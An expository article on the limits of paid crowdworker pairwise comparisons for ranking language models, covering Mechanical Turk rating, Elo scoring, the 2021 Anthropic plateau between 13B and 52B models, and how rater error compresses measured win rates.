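# Limits of crowdworker judgement as a measure of language model capability

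## How paid raters compare language models

A language model is a program that continues text. It can answer a question or summarise an article, but much of its output, such as a letter of condolence or a plain-English account of a lease, cannot be marked against an answer key. Developers therefore often pay people to look at two responses to the same request and say which is better, a task called pairwise comparison. For years most of these people were crowdworkers, who take on short paid tasks through an online platform and usually have no specialist qualification for them.

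Some differences between two language models are too small for paid raters to detect. Which differences they can detect depends on what they know, what the developer asked them to look for, and how long their pay allows them to read.

### One comparison, from request to payment

*A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (Askell, Bai and colleagues, 2021) describes a typical set-up, used at the AI developer Anthropic. A worker opened a chat window and typed a request of their own choosing. Two models, which the experimenters had picked for that conversation, each wrote one response. The experimenters randomised which response was labelled A and which B, in case people favour one position. They also displayed both responses at the speed of the slowest model, since a difference in speed might have helped the worker guess which model wrote which. The worker picked a response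 and typed the next message, and the two models answered again.

The experiment collected about 6,000 comparisons, usually three to five per conversation, so they came from roughly 1,200 to 2,000 conversations. The number of conversations better reflects how much independent evidence there was, because comparisons within a conversation share a worker and often a topic. Askell and colleagues also noted that a weak early response might affect where the later dialogue could go.

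The workers came from Amazon Mechanical Turk, then a large marketplace for small online tasks. Amazon's *FAQs* described how payment worked. When a worker accepted a task, a timer started and ran up to a limit set by the requester, the customer who had posted the task. After the worker submitted the work, the requester had 30 days to approve and pay for it or reject it. Requesters could add a bonus for good work, but the basic pay was a fixed sum per finished task, however long it took. Hara, Adams and colleagues (2017), in *A Data-Driven Analysis of Workers' Earnings on Amazon Mechanical Turk*, recorded 2,676 workers doing 3.8 million tasks and found median earnings of about $2 an hour, though the figure depends on how one counts unpaid time such as searching for tasks.

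Mechanical Turk opened in late 2005 and once had more than 500,000 workers signed up, according to *Mechanical Turk is Closing. The Workers Who Built AI Are Still Here* by Kauffman (2026), who had worked on the platform full time. Requesters could filter workers, and Amazon's *Selecting eligible workers* lists the common filters: how many tasks a worker had completed successfully, what percentage of the worker's tasks requesters had approved, which country or US state the worker lived in, and whether the worker held the "Masters" qualification. The 2021 raters lived in the US and held the Masters qualification.

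Amazon granted Mechanical Turk workers the title of Master automatically, without an exam or application, using statistical models that drew on approval rates, time on the platform and the variety of work done. A Master had a long record of satisfying many requesters, which is a decent sign of diligence but doesn't show whether the person can follow a proof or spot a wrong drug dose. Using the title to pick raters is also somewhat circular. A requester who cannot tell which of two responses is better has no grounds for rejecting a worker who chose the worse one, so bad judgement of this kind may never lower an approval rate. The title's value was doubtful even for simpler work. CloudResearch's *selecting worker requirements*, a vendor's guide for people running online studies, reports no evidence that Masters were worth the extra 5% fee for basic surveys.

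Mechanical Turk closed permanently on September 30, 2026 (Amazon, *Closure FAQs*, 2026). Rating work had already been shifting towards people with professional backgrounds. PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026) describes platforms such as Mercor, which place doctors, lawyers and engineers with AI developers to teach and grade models. Bianet's *Humans in the machine* (2026) reports that this workforce also includes laid-off professionals, underemployed writers, employees with a side job and recent graduates with advanced degrees who cannot find other work.

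The work has changed, as have the people who do it. 凤凰网's *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* (2026), a Chinese-language report whose title means "Their new job is teaching AI to replace them", describes the work of a former journalist, given the pseudonym Katya. On her first Mercor project, she wrote sample requests, an ideal answer to each, and a detailed list of the criteria that made the answer ideal. Each task took several hours. Her second project was closer to classic rating. She scored chatbots' conversations with real users on criteria such as following instructions and suitable tone. Mercor says about 30,000 professionals work on its platform each week. A choice between two answers is still the easiest kind of rating to analyse, and most published experiments use it.

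The instructions for the 2021 workers, which the GitHub user jareddk published in *TRAIN AN AI ASSISTANT TO BE HELPFUL AND HONEST*, fit on one screen. Workers were to treat the AI "like a friend or an expert" and choose the more helpful and honest response. If the two seemed about equal, or the worker was unsure, there was a smaller A or B button to click. Workers were also warned that the AI might make up information and web addresses, and advised to "fact check it if you can". The suggested tasks included getting a recipe for a cherry tart, fixing a bug in JavaScript and explaining a convoluted legal contract.

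Anyone can roughly judge a recipe, but comparing two summaries of a contract requires reading the contract. A worker paid per task who read it would have earned less per hour than one who skimmed. Because raters were invited to make up their own tasks, they also supplied the test questions as well as the scores. If they never thought to ask anything hard, the results would have compared the models only on easy requests.

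### From choices to scores

The first summary of raters' choices is the observed win rate, w, the share of comparisons in which they chose a given model's response. This is easy to interpret for two models, but ten models form 45 pairs, and a developer wants to place all ten on a single scale.

The common solution comes from chess. An Elo score is a rating fitted to win rates, such that the gap between two ratings gives the expected result of a match. If one model leads another by D points, then

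win rate = 1 / (1 + 10^(−D/400))

A lead of zero gives a win rate of 1/(1 + 1), or 50%. For a lead of 100 points, 10^(−0.25) is about 0.56, and 1/1.56 is 64%. For 200 points, 10^(−0.5) is about 0.32, and 1/1.32 is 76%. Solving the formula for the lead gives D = 400 × log10(w/(1 − w)), where w is the win rate. A model that wins 55% of comparisons has odds of 0.55/0.45, or 1.22, whose base-10 logarithm is 0.087, so its lead is about 35 points. The constant 400 only sets the units, with a 400-point lead corresponding to odds of 10 to 1 (Boubdir, Kim and colleagues, *Elo Uncovered*, 2023).

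The Bradley-Terry model assumes that each competitor has one fixed strength, and that the odds of one beating another equal the ratio of their strengths.

It is a strong assumption that a single score for each model can predict how often it beats any other. Suppose model A beats B in 64% of comparisons and B beats C in 64%. The odds are 16 to 9 each time, so A should beat C with odds of 256 to 81, or 76% of the time, and a developer can predict that figure without paying raters to compare A and C. But the prediction holds only if "better" means the same thing in every pairing. If A beats B on friendliness and B beats C on correct code, A might not beat C 76% of the time, or even most of the time. A single score also averages over whatever requests the raters happened to type, so a model that is stronger than its rivals at law but weaker at small talk will gain or lose points as the mix of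 requests changes, even if the model stays the same.

Boubdir and colleagues tested how reliable the scores are, partly with simulated raters whose true preferences they could set. They used the chess procedure, which updates ratings after every match. The new rating is the old one plus K × (S − E), where S is 1 for a win and 0 for a loss, E is the win rate expected from the current ratings, and K sets the size of the step. With K at 16 and two equally rated models, one win raises the winner's rating by 8 points. The order of the matches affects the final ratings, so they simulated 1,000 comparisons between two models and reshuffled the sequence. When one model's true win rate was 60% or more, the ratings were stable. Near 50%, a single sequence was unreliable and could rank the weaker model first. Averaging the ratings over at least 100 reshufflings corrected this.

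Reshuffling cannot fix every ranking error. In another of their simulations, A beat B 75% of the time and B beat C 51% of the time, yet the ratings averaged over 100 orderings, at the smallest step size, still placed C about 19 points above B. A likely reason is chance, since a true rate of 51% can easily show up as 49% in a thousand comparisons, and reshuffling only reuses the same thousand. Askell and colleagues avoided the ordering problem by fitting all their scores at once to the full table of win rates, which is the better practice for models that do not change between matches. Their method still relies on the Bradley-Terry assumption, and it does not correct the raters' errors, which carry through the win rates into the scores. Chess, where the rating scale comes from, avoids this last problem because players agree on who won.

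### Agreement and accuracy

The result of a pairwise comparison is a rater's opinion, unlike the result of a chess game, so the obvious check is to ask another rater. Agreement is how often two raters, or two groups of raters, give the same label to the same item. Researchers like to report agreement because measuring it doesn't require an answer key, but for the same reason it doesn't show whether the raters are right.

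Let q be rater accuracy: the probability that a rater picks the response that really is better, with 0.5 meaning a guess. If two raters judge independently, each with accuracy q, they agree when both are right or both are wrong, so

agreement = q² + (1 − q)²

If two raters each independently pick the better response with probability q = 0.8, they agree 0.64 + 0.04 = 68% of the time, compared with 50% for two raters who flip coins. Raters who pick the *worse* response four times out of five (q = 0.2) also agree 68% of the time, because the sum is then 0.04 + 0.64. The agreement rate alone therefore doesn't show whether a pool of raters is good or consistently misled.

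Nobody expects raters to prefer the worse response on every kind of request, but they may well do so on particular kinds, because they do not err independently. Suppose one explanation of a contract is correct and hedged, and another is fluent, confident and wrong about who pays for repairs. Ten raters without legal training may all choose the second, giving 100% agreement and zero accuracy on that item. If half the items in a study are like this and the other half are easy enough that every rater is right, agreement will be perfect but accuracy will be only 50%, the same as choosing at random.

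Gold questions, which are tasks with known answers mixed in among the others, test accuracy only where the developer already knows the answer. Most are meant to catch raters who are not paying attention, and passing one about a cherry tart is no evidence that a rater can read a contract. Low agreement between raters is also ambiguous. It may mean that the raters were careless, that the two responses were nearly equal in merit, or that careful raters wanted different things. In the last case, there may be no error to correct.

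### Preference and capability

Whether a rater can be wrong depends on what the developer asked. In *Comparison Labeling Instructions* (June 2023), the machine learning researcher Nathan Lambert had raters compare two answers on a scale from 1 (A is much better) to 8 (B is much better), and defined "helpful" as "whatever answer you personally find more useful". A rater who follows that instruction sincerely cannot make a mistake, because they are only reporting their own preference. If they resemble the people who will use the product, that preference is exactly what the developer needs to know.

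Comparing models on capability means finding out which can do more, such as write code that runs, give a proof that holds, or describe a contract accurately. Which response is better does not depend on anyone's opinion, so there is a true win rate, p, the share of requests on which one model's response is better by the stated criterion. A rater's choice is good evidence about p only to the extent that the rater can tell which response is better. A rater who cannot tell will still choose one, perhaps the longer or more confident response.

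Many instructions to raters mix taste with fact. The 2021 workers had to pick the more "helpful and honest" response, and each worker decided how to weigh the two. Mercor's *Example RLHF guidelines* at least set an order. The worker writes a request, then ranks the outputs by helpfulness, accuracy and harmlessness, with helpfulness first. Read strictly, this lets a more helpful answer with an error outrank a less helpful answer without one. That may be defensible for building a pleasant assistant, but it is a poor test of which model knows more, and the resulting Elo score would look the same in either use.

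In October 2023, when Anthropic still relied mainly on A/B tests with crowdworkers for human evaluation, its post *Challenges in evaluating AI systems* credited these tests with two benefits. They resembled real use, because people held a conversation with the model instead of giving it a multiple-choice exam, and they allowed the company to rank models against one another. The resemblance to real use was valuable at the time, since the same post reported that trivial formatting changes, such as replacing round brackets with square ones, could shift accuracy on a popular multiple-choice test by about 5%.

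Anthropic identified three limitations of using paid workers to compare language models. The tests were slow and expensive because they required paying for platforms, building interfaces and designing instructions. Workers who probed models for harmful output risked being exposed to it. Helpfulness and harmlessness also conflicted, since a model can avoid all harm by refusing every request, and no one could say what score on each would be enough.

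The remaining limitation bears most directly on capability. Anthropic noted that results could vary significantly with the evaluators' creativity, motivation and ability to spot flaws. Creativity affects what workers ask, motivation affects how closely they read the two responses, and the ability to spot flaws affects whether close reading helps. The second benefit, the ranking, therefore always depends on the particular pool of workers, and a pool better at spotting flaws might produce a different ranking. Anthropic had reason to know this from its 2021 tests, in which scores barely differed between its two largest models, though the researchers did not believe the two were equally capable.

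## The 2021 experiment in which ratings stopped separating larger models

In 2021, Askell and colleagues compared five models that differed mainly in size, which is measured by the number of parameters, the values adjusted during training. The models had about 200 million (200M), 800M, 3 billion (3B), 13B and 52B parameters, so each was roughly four times as large as the one before. Larger models built the same way usually perform better, so the experimenters could predict the correct order before collecting any ratings. This prediction, which developers rarely have when they pay people to compare models, let the experiment test the raters as well as the models.

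None of the five models had been specially trained as an assistant, so the experimenters showed them how to behave by putting a script of sample conversations before every request. jareddk published the script and the workers' instructions. In one conversation, a person asks about the June 1996 election in Bangladesh, and the assistant warns that its memory is hazy before answering. In another, it recites a poem and then admits that it may have misremembered it. Since all five models had the same manner to imitate, a worker comparing two of them probably relied less on tone and more on content than someone comparing two companies' products.

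### Win rates at each fourfold step

The results for neighbouring sizes, with each win rate converted to an Elo lead, were as follows.

| Comparison | Larger model's win rate | Elo lead (approx.) |
|---|---|---|
| 800M against 200M | 66% | 115 |
| 3B against 800M | 60% | 70 |
| 13B against 3B | 66% | 115 |
| 52B against 13B | 55% | 35 |

The first three steps add up to about 300 points, an average of 100 for each fourfold increase in size. Elo scores rose roughly in line with the logarithm of model size up to 13B, then barely changed. If the trend had continued, the 52B model would have led the 13B model by about 100 points and won 64% of their comparisons.

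The gap between the 13B and 52B models looks even smaller when each is compared with the 3B model, which lost to both 66% of the time. The 13B model beat the 3B model with odds of 1.94 to 1, and the 52B model beat the 13B model with odds of 1.22 to 1. Under the Bradley-Terry model, these odds multiply to 2.37 to 1, so the 52B model should have beaten the 3B model 70% of the time. The difference of four percentage points could easily be chance, but it means that even the 35-point lead in the table may overstate the 52B model's advantage.

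### Hurried raters, chance or easy requests

Askell and colleagues suggested that the raters were the limiting factor, since they had received little training and had an implicit incentive to finish quickly. This is plausible, because very small models often lose track of a conversation, and even a skimming reader will notice that. The same reader may miss the difference between a 13B and a 52B model if it is mostly an occasional wrong date or missing step.

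The experiment did not test this explanation. Testing it would have required training some workers more than others, or paying some differently, and seeing whether the gap between the two models widened. Later in the paper, the researchers treated the plateau only as a hint that workers need more detailed instructions.

Sampling error could also have produced a small gap. Five models form ten pairs, so an even split of about 6,000 comparisons would give each pair 600. If those 600 choices were independent, a win rate of 55% would have a 95% margin of error of about 4 points, giving a range of 51% to 59%, below the 64% predicted by the trend. But choices from the same conversation were not independent. In the worst case, the four or so choices in each conversation all repeat the first, and 600 comparisons carry only as much information as 150 independent ones. The margin is then about 8 points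 and the range is 47% to 63%, still just below the predicted 64%.

The 52B model also fell short of the trend against the 3B model. If the trend had continued, it would have led by about 215 points and won 78% of the time. It won 66%, and the worst-case margin of error reaches only 74%. Because two mostly separate sets of comparisons fell short, chance is unlikely to explain the whole shortfall, though it might explain part of it. The 3B model led the 800M model by only 70 points. If the 52B model had led the 13B model by the same amount, it would have won 60% of the time against the 13B model and 74% against the 3B model. The first figure is within its worst-case margin and the second is at the edge of its margin, so the gains could have slowed instead of stopping.

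Showing that two models' ratings are equal requires a different kind of test, for whether the gap is smaller than a stated margin. *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026) applied one to human grades of current systems. In a top group of eight models, all 28 pairs were equivalent to within 5 percentage points, even when the analysts left out the most extreme grader. That is much stronger evidence of equal grades than a 55% win rate. Without an independent ordering such as model size, though, equal grades do not establish that the models are equally capable.

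The 13B and 52B models may really have been about equally good at everyday conversation. One of the suggested tasks was to comfort a parent whose daughter had left for college, and it isn't obvious that this needs a model larger than 13B. Results on other tests count against a real plateau. Askell and colleagues found that the benefits of simple measures such as the script increased with model size and carried over to other evaluations. In a follow-up from the same company, *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) trained preference models, which predict the response a worker will choose, in seven sizes up to 52B. These had the same specifications as the 2021 models, and their accuracy also rose roughly in line with the logarithm of size. Both results are trends over the whole range of sizes, so they make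 a plateau at 13B unlikely but don't rule it out.

In the follow-up, Bai and colleagues started with a 52B model that performed about as well as the one with the script. They trained it further by reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which rewards a model for responses that a preference model scores highly. Workers clearly preferred the result, which showed that a 52B model still had plenty of room to improve in ordinary conversation. The 2021 plateau was therefore a limit on noticing the particular difference that a fourfold increase in size had made, rather than a fixed limit on what such workers could notice. It is less surprising that they saw the improvement from RLHF, because it aimed directly at what they liked.

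That leaves the possibility that the requests were too easy. Suppose the 52B model would win 64% of comparisons on demanding requests, while on all others both responses are fine and workers in effect toss a coin. If a third of requests are demanding, the overall win rate is

(1/3 × 64%) + (2/3 × 50%) ≈ 55%

which is what the workers' choices gave. The same mix of requests could still separate the smaller models well, because a 200M model fails at easy requests too. There is some evidence that the workers avoided difficult subjects. The 2021 instructions suggested fixing a bug in JavaScript, yet Bai and colleagues reported that their own data contained few conversations about code, and that the workers most likely had little coding expertise.

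Tests with fixed questions cannot show whether easy requests or hurried raters caused the plateau, because in both cases the 52B model would be better and would score higher on questions that researchers had chosen and could mark themselves. The two causes may also have worked together, since workers paid per task have a reason to make requests that are quick to judge. Researchers could try to separate them by giving the original conversations to careful readers with plenty of time. The requests or the models would explain the plateau if those readers also chose the 52B model only 55% of the time, whereas a rate of 64% or more would point to the original raters. On the published evidence, the raters' haste is a reasonable guess, but easy requests remain a serious alternative explanation.

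### The follow-up with selected workers

Bai and colleagues kept much the same interface but chose their workers differently. They conjectured that people who wrote well and had interesting conversations with the AI would also be better judges of its responses. So they spot-checked the workers' writing, which was easier than checking their choices. About 20 workers had produced roughly 80% of the data, and the researchers kept working with some of them. They also added people from the freelance platform Upwork, whom they could pay by the hour. The regular group had about 30 people. Of the 28 who answered a survey, 20 had a college degree or higher, but only four had a graduate or professional degree.

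The team's quality checks cast doubt on the conjecture. The team asked workers to review one another's conversations, and considered using each worker's performance as a reviewer to estimate the quality of the conversations that worker wrote. The two matched poorly. The measure was noisy, but one would expect a closer match if good writers were reliably good judges.

Agreement between workers was no better as a filter. Workers who often raised difficult topics tended to get lower agreement scores, because the responses they saw were harder to choose between. Dismissing workers for low agreement would therefore have removed some of the people who asked the most demanding questions, and made the requests even easier.

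Bai and colleagues also compared the workers' choices with those of Anthropic's researchers on about 320 comparisons. The two groups agreed only about 63% of the time, which Bai and colleagues called poor compared with similar projects. If the researchers were always right, the workers' accuracy would be 63%. If both groups were equally accurate and made their mistakes independently, the workers' accuracy would be about 75%, because 0.755² + 0.245² is about 0.63. Both assumptions are questionable. Most of the responses came from 52B models, so many pairs were probably close in quality. The team also suspected the sample was unrepresentative, since their preference models were several points less accurate on it than on the full test set.

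The largest preference model, which had learned to imitate the workers, agreed with the researchers slightly more often than the workers did. This is probably because mistakes peculiar to one worker tend to cancel out when a model learns from tens of thousands of choices. That does not happen with mistakes that many workers share, such as one described in the paper, where workers often preferred responses containing web links that did not work.

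The longer version of the workers' instructions told them to view any link with great suspicion, because the assistant had no internet access. Opening a link takes a few seconds and no expertise. Bai and colleagues called dead links probably one of the simplest "lies" to debunk, though they had not expected workers to do much fact-checking. The workers were skipping a check they were able to make, which is the best support in either paper for the 2021 explanation, but it doesn't show that skipped checks caused the plateau.

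In a separate comparison, Bai and colleagues hired professional writers to compose exemplary conversations, then had an RLHF model answer the same requests. One request concerned the origin of the word "gaol". The writer traced it to the Old French "gayole" and the Medieval Latin "gabiola", while the model gave "gaolie" and "gaolium". Bai and colleagues thought most readers would struggle to spot the model's mistakes without consulting reference material. They concluded that human feedback no longer properly penalises errors once they are subtle enough.

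The comparison with the writers also produced an inconsistent ranking. Workers preferred a model trained to be helpful and harmless over the writers 56% of the time. They preferred a model trained only to be helpful over the writers just 51% of the time, even though workers judging helpfulness usually preferred the second kind of model to the first. Bai and colleagues attributed this to the requests, which differed from those workers usually typed, and described many of them as "softball questions". If they are right, changing the requests was enough to reverse the order of two models, which gives some support to the idea that easy requests also affected the 2021 scores.

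When Bai and colleagues compared models of different sizes that had learned to behave as if they had read the script, the Elo scores were closer together than in 2021. The main change in method was that the team had stopped using top-p sampling, a setting that prevents a model from choosing very unlikely words. Removing it may have added random slips to the responses. The team also offered two other possible reasons. The mix of workers had changed, and their expectations may have changed too, because by then they were used to better models. Less accurate raters would also bring the scores closer together, since their mistakes pull win rates towards 50%. The researchers also discarded comparisons in which a worker had expressed only the weakest preference, which should have widened the gaps between scores.

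The workers' choices became harder to predict as the responses improved. The final preference model predicted 74% of choices between responses from the earliest models. It predicted 70% for the next batch, in which a preference model had picked the best of several candidate responses (usually 16), and 67% for the newest RLHF models. Bai and colleagues took this as a sign that good responses are harder to tell apart than mediocre ones. However, two very good responses are also more likely to be nearly equal in quality, which may explain part of the fall even if judging them is no harder.

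## How rater error shrinks the measured gap between two models

When a rater picks the worse of two responses, the win goes to the wrong model. The better model gives the better response more often, so it loses more wins to these mistakes than it gains, and its observed win rate moves towards 50%. This shrinks the measured gap even when raters have no bias towards the weaker model.

### The compression formula

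Suppose model A gives the better response on a share p of requests, and raters pick the better response with probability q, whichever model wrote it. Model A can win a comparison in two ways. Either its response is better and the rater notices, which has probability pq, or its response is worse and the rater gets it wrong, which has probability (1 − p)(1 − q). The observed win rate is the sum:

w = pq + (1 − p)(1 − q)

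Chen, Bennett and colleagues (2013), in *Pairwise Ranking Aggregation in a Crowdsourced Setting*, used this expression to rank items from the choices of crowdworkers who differed in reliability. Subtracting one half from both sides and collecting terms gives a more convenient form:

w − 1/2 = (2q − 1)(p − 1/2)

Suppose one model gives the better answer in a share p of comparisons, and a rater picks the better answer with probability q. The model's measured lead over an even split is then its true lead, p − 1/2, multiplied by 2q − 1. This factor is 1 for a perfect rater and 0 for one who guesses. If the rater is right 75% of the time, the measured lead is half the true lead.

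Workers in Anthropic's 2022 follow-up agreed with the company's researchers about 63% of the time, which suggests a realistic value for q. If the researchers were always right, q was 0.63 and the factor was 0.26. A model that truly wins 60% of the time then has an observed win rate of 0.5 + 0.26 × 0.1, or 52.6%, and its 70-point Elo lead is measured as about 18 points.

A smaller lead also takes more comparisons to detect. With n independent comparisons, a win rate near 50% has a standard error of about 0.5/√n. To have an 80% chance of a significant result in a two-sided test at the 5% level, the lead must be about 2.8 standard errors (1.96 for the test and 0.84 for the 80%). The number needed is therefore

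n ≈ (1.4 / (w − 1/2))²

For a true win rate of 60%, rater accuracy has the following effect.

| Rater accuracy (q) | Observed win rate (w) | Apparent Elo lead | Comparisons needed (approx.) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | 60% | 70 | 200 |
| 0.90 | 58% | 56 | 310 |
| 0.75 | 55% | 35 | 780 |
| 0.63 | 52.6% | 18 | 2,900 |
| 0.55 | 51% | 7 | 19,600 |

The number of comparisons needed to detect a gap between two models rises with the square of the factor by which rater error shrinks it, so raters with 63% accuracy need about 15 times as many comparisons as perfect ones. They need even more if several comparisons come from the same conversation. Rater error also pushes the measured win rate towards 50%, where Boubdir and colleagues found Elo ratings unstable.

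Accuracy also limits the lead that raters can report. If model A were better on every request, p would be 1 and w would equal q. Raters with 63% accuracy would give it a lead of about 92 Elo points, however much better its responses were.

A developer who knows q can reverse the formula and estimate p as 1/2 + (w − 1/2)/(2q − 1). *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) examined this kind of correction, which epidemiologists use for imperfect diagnostic tests. The correction removes the bias but enlarges the random error by the same factor as the lead. With 600 independent comparisons, the margin of error on w is about 4 percentage points. At q = 0.63, the margin on the corrected figure is about 15 points, so if the estimate is 60%, the true value could be anywhere from 45% to 75%.

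The estimate of rater accuracy is also uncertain. An estimate of q = 0.63 from 320 comparisons with known answers has a margin of error of about 5 percentage points. Even if w were known to be exactly 52.6%, the true win rate could be anywhere between 57% and 67%. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) reports the same problem with language models as judges. The standard correction gave intervals too wide to be of much use. Newer methods, which combine a small set of trusted labels with many noisy ones, did better, but their intervals were still 27 to 30 percentage points wide on average. A developer with inaccurate raters mostly needs better raters or many more comparisons.

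### Why constant error cannot cause a plateau

If q is the same for every pair of models, all leads shrink by the same factor. A 10-point lead still looks twice as large as a 5-point lead, and steady improvements still look steady. The 2021 experiment showed a different pattern, with clear improvements up to the 13B model and then a small one.

Askell and colleagues report that the 13B model beat the 200M model in 87% of comparisons in that experiment. The measured win rate w cannot exceed the workers' accuracy q, so their accuracy on that pairing must have been about 87% or higher, apart from sampling error. If it had been at least 87% on every pairing, the 52B model's 55% win rate over the 13B model would correspond to a true rate of at most 57%. The earlier steps of 66%, 60% and 66% would correspond to at most 72%, 64% and 72%, so the step from 13B to 52B would still be much smaller than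 the others.

So either the true gap narrowed, or the workers became less accurate when both responses were good. If the earlier trend did continue, their accuracy on the two largest models must have fallen to between 63% and 68%, assuming it was between 87% and 100% on the earlier steps. The low end matches the agreement rate in the follow-up, but this may be a coincidence, since the follow-up used different workers and mostly better models.

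The observed win rate alone cannot show whether two models are close in quality or the raters are inaccurate, because it depends only on the product of 2q − 1 and p − 1/2, where q is rater accuracy and p is the true win rate. An observed rate of 55% is equally consistent with 87% accuracy and a true win rate of 57%, or 63% accuracy and a true win rate of 69%. To distinguish these cases, a developer has to measure rater accuracy on pairs similar in kind and quality to the outputs being compared. Gold questions that pair a good answer with an obviously bad one will overestimate accuracy.

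### Thurstone's model and the just noticeable difference

People comparing almost anything, from weights to handwriting, are less accurate when the two items are close. *A Law of Comparative Judgment* (1927), by the psychologist Louis Thurstone, starts from the fact that people who judge the same pair twice do not always give the same answer. Thurstone supposed that the perceived quality of a specimen of handwriting varies around a typical value from one viewing to the next, and he named the standard deviation of this variation the discriminal dispersion. In his model, the judge picks whichever specimen seems better at that moment.

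In the simplest version of the model, the two specimens vary independently and have the same dispersion, σ. If their typical values are d apart, the one with the higher value wins with probability

Φ(d / (σ√2))

where Φ(x) is the share of a normal distribution that lies below a point x standard deviations above its mean. The √2 is there because both specimens vary.

A difference is "just noticeable" if people detect it in a chosen share of attempts. Thurstone's *Three Psychophysical Laws* gives the customary share as 75%, which in this model requires a difference of about 0.95σ. Detection rates fall gradually below that point, to 63% for a difference half as large and 57% for one a quarter as large. A developer can therefore detect a difference well below the just noticeable one by collecting more votes, if the raters' mistakes are random. Hurried reading increases σ, which makes every difference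 harder to detect.

Thurstone's model fits the smaller language models of 2021 well. Adding up the three steps from 200M to 13B on his scale predicts that the 13B model should beat the 200M model 86% of the time, and it won 87%. Adding the small last step, from 13B to 52B, predicts that the 52B model should beat the 200M model about 89% of the time, but it won 84%. That difference could be due to chance, but it gives no sign that comparing the two largest models directly had hidden a larger gap between them.

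Thurstone's model allows for a plateau in two ways. The typical difference d may shrink, for instance because both models already do well on the requests that workers choose, or σ may grow, because good responses are harder to assess than poor ones. Thurstone worked through a case of growing dispersion in *Equally Often Noticed Differences*. Specimen B is better than A and C is better than B, and the dispersion grows by half at each step. Judges prefer B to A and C to B equally often, 71% of the time, even though the gap between B and C is one and a half times the gap between A and B.

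Now suppose the gaps are equal and the dispersion still grows by half at each step. The win rates for four successive improvements would fall from 71% to 64%, 60% and 57%, even though the improvements are the same size. The 2021 rates did not decline this smoothly, so growing dispersion could explain them on its own only if it began rather suddenly around 13B.

Side-by-side comparison removes one source of variation. Thurstone noted that a judge in a generous mood will see more merit than usual in both specimens, which leaves the difference between them about the same. But he also noted that an unusually fine specimen can make the other look worse, which exaggerates the difference.

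The scale measures perceived quality, and the law of comparative judgement has no outside standard for a correct choice. Thurstone wrote that the proportions are merely proportions of similar judgements. If every rater finds confident prose more convincing, it gets a higher value on the scale, whether or not its content is right. He also warned against assuming that judgements are normally distributed when a group is "split in some curious way with prejudices for or against particular elements".

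### Random error and shared error

Suppose three raters judge every request, each with accuracy 0.63, and their mistakes are independent. The majority is right if all three are right or exactly two are:

0.63³ + 3 × 0.63² × 0.37 ≈ 0.69

With around 40 such raters, the majority would be right about 95% of the time. This is useful when the developer needs a reliable label for each request, but it is an inefficient way to find out which of two models wins more often. With a true win rate of 60%, majorities of three would need about 1,350 requests, or 4,050 votes, while single raters would need 2,900 requests with one vote each. If new requests are easy to get, it is better to use each vote on a new one.

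Majority voting adds nothing when raters make the same mistakes, like the ten who all chose the wrong account of a contract. If every rater is right on the same 63% of requests, the majority is also right on 63%, however many raters there are. *Odds Law* (2026) proves more generally that, as a group grows, the majority's error rate approaches the share of cases in which some common cause makes a typical member more likely to be wrong than right. If common causes make members less reliable but still more likely to be right than wrong, the error rate approaches zero.

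Statisticians express the loss as an effective number of raters. If n raters' errors have an average correlation of γ, their votes vary as much as those of

n / (1 + (n − 1)γ)

independent raters. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) measured this for nine language models that labelled 1,000 items with known answers. The average correlation was 0.39, so the nine were worth about 2.2 independent judges. All nine were wrong on 51 items, whereas independent errors would have produced less than one such item. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026), ten judges were worth 3.5, and treating their votes as independent understated the variance of the average vote by a factor of 2.85. Crowdworkers may share more or fewer errors than language models do, but the formula is the same for them.

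Raters can make the same mistakes without favouring either model. If they all misjudge the same difficult requests, and the mistakes transfer the same fraction of each model's true wins to the other, the compression formula still holds and the gap only shrinks. Mistakes that favour one model can reverse the order of the two.

For example, suppose model A is better on 70% of requests. In 30% of comparisons, raters see the substance and choose correctly. In the rest they go by style, and style favours A only 40% of the time. Then

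w = (0.3 × 0.7) + (0.7 × 0.4) = 0.49

and the better model narrowly loses. More votes would only make the developer more confident in the wrong order.

If style is unrelated to which response is better, these raters are right 62% of the time overall, about as often as the raters in the earlier example. They are right 58% of the time when A's response is better and 72% of the time when B's is. If they had been right 62% of the time in both cases, A would have won 55% of comparisons. Overall accuracy is therefore little evidence that a ranking is safe unless the developer also checks accuracy separately for the cases where each model's response is better.

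Fiedler found a case of this kind among language models that marked exam answers as right or wrong. On biology questions, one judge marked one model's answers much more accurately than another's. The factor that corresponds to 2q − 1 was 0.38 for the first model and 0.09 for the second. Fiedler shows that correcting both models' scores with a single error rate can produce a confident result in the wrong direction, as it did in the biology data.

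Chen and colleagues tried to deal with unreliable workers by estimating each worker's accuracy from the comparisons themselves. Their method gives a random guesser no weight and reverses the votes of someone who is consistently wrong. It cannot identify a bias that most workers share, because the fitted ranking contains the bias too, and the few workers without it look unreliable.

Bugakova, Fedorova and colleagues (2019), in *Aggregation of pairwise comparisons with reduction of biases*, modelled a worker who judges on merit with some probability and otherwise responds to an irrelevant feature, such as which item is on the left or its background. This has the same form as the style example. The method produced more accurate rankings than earlier methods on real data, but the developer must name the feature in advance and know that it is irrelevant. That is easy for screen position but harder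 for response length, because a longer answer may really be more complete.

### From pairs of models to whole rankings

Jha (2026), in *Whose Gold?*, measured how much the choice of raters matters. The main dataset, MultiPref, has 10,461 comparisons among six models, each judged by two crowdworkers and two screened experts. The two experts gave different labels half the time, so Jha focused on the 2,885 comparisons where the crowdworkers agreed with each other and so did the experts. The two groups still picked opposite winners in 9.2% of these, but Jha got the same ranking of the six models from either group's labels.

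The compression formula accounts for both results. If the experts are always correct and the crowdworkers are wrong on 9.2% of comparisons, ignoring ties, then q is about 0.91, and every lead shrinks by 18% while the ranking stays the same. The six models' win rates spanned about 20 percentage points, so this shrinkage would lower the best model's win rate and raise the worst model's by roughly 2 points each. Jha found that switching from experts to crowdworkers changed individual models' win rates by −2.1 to +2.8 points.

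Jha's interpretation is less reassuring. If the shifts are independent across models, the difference between two models' shifts has a standard deviation of 2.6 points, and models closer together than that can easily swap ranks. Ten models spread evenly over the same range would be 2.2 points apart. Each of the nine neighbouring pairs would have about a 20% chance of swapping, and the chance of at least one swap would be 86%. With twenty models, at least one swap would be almost certain.

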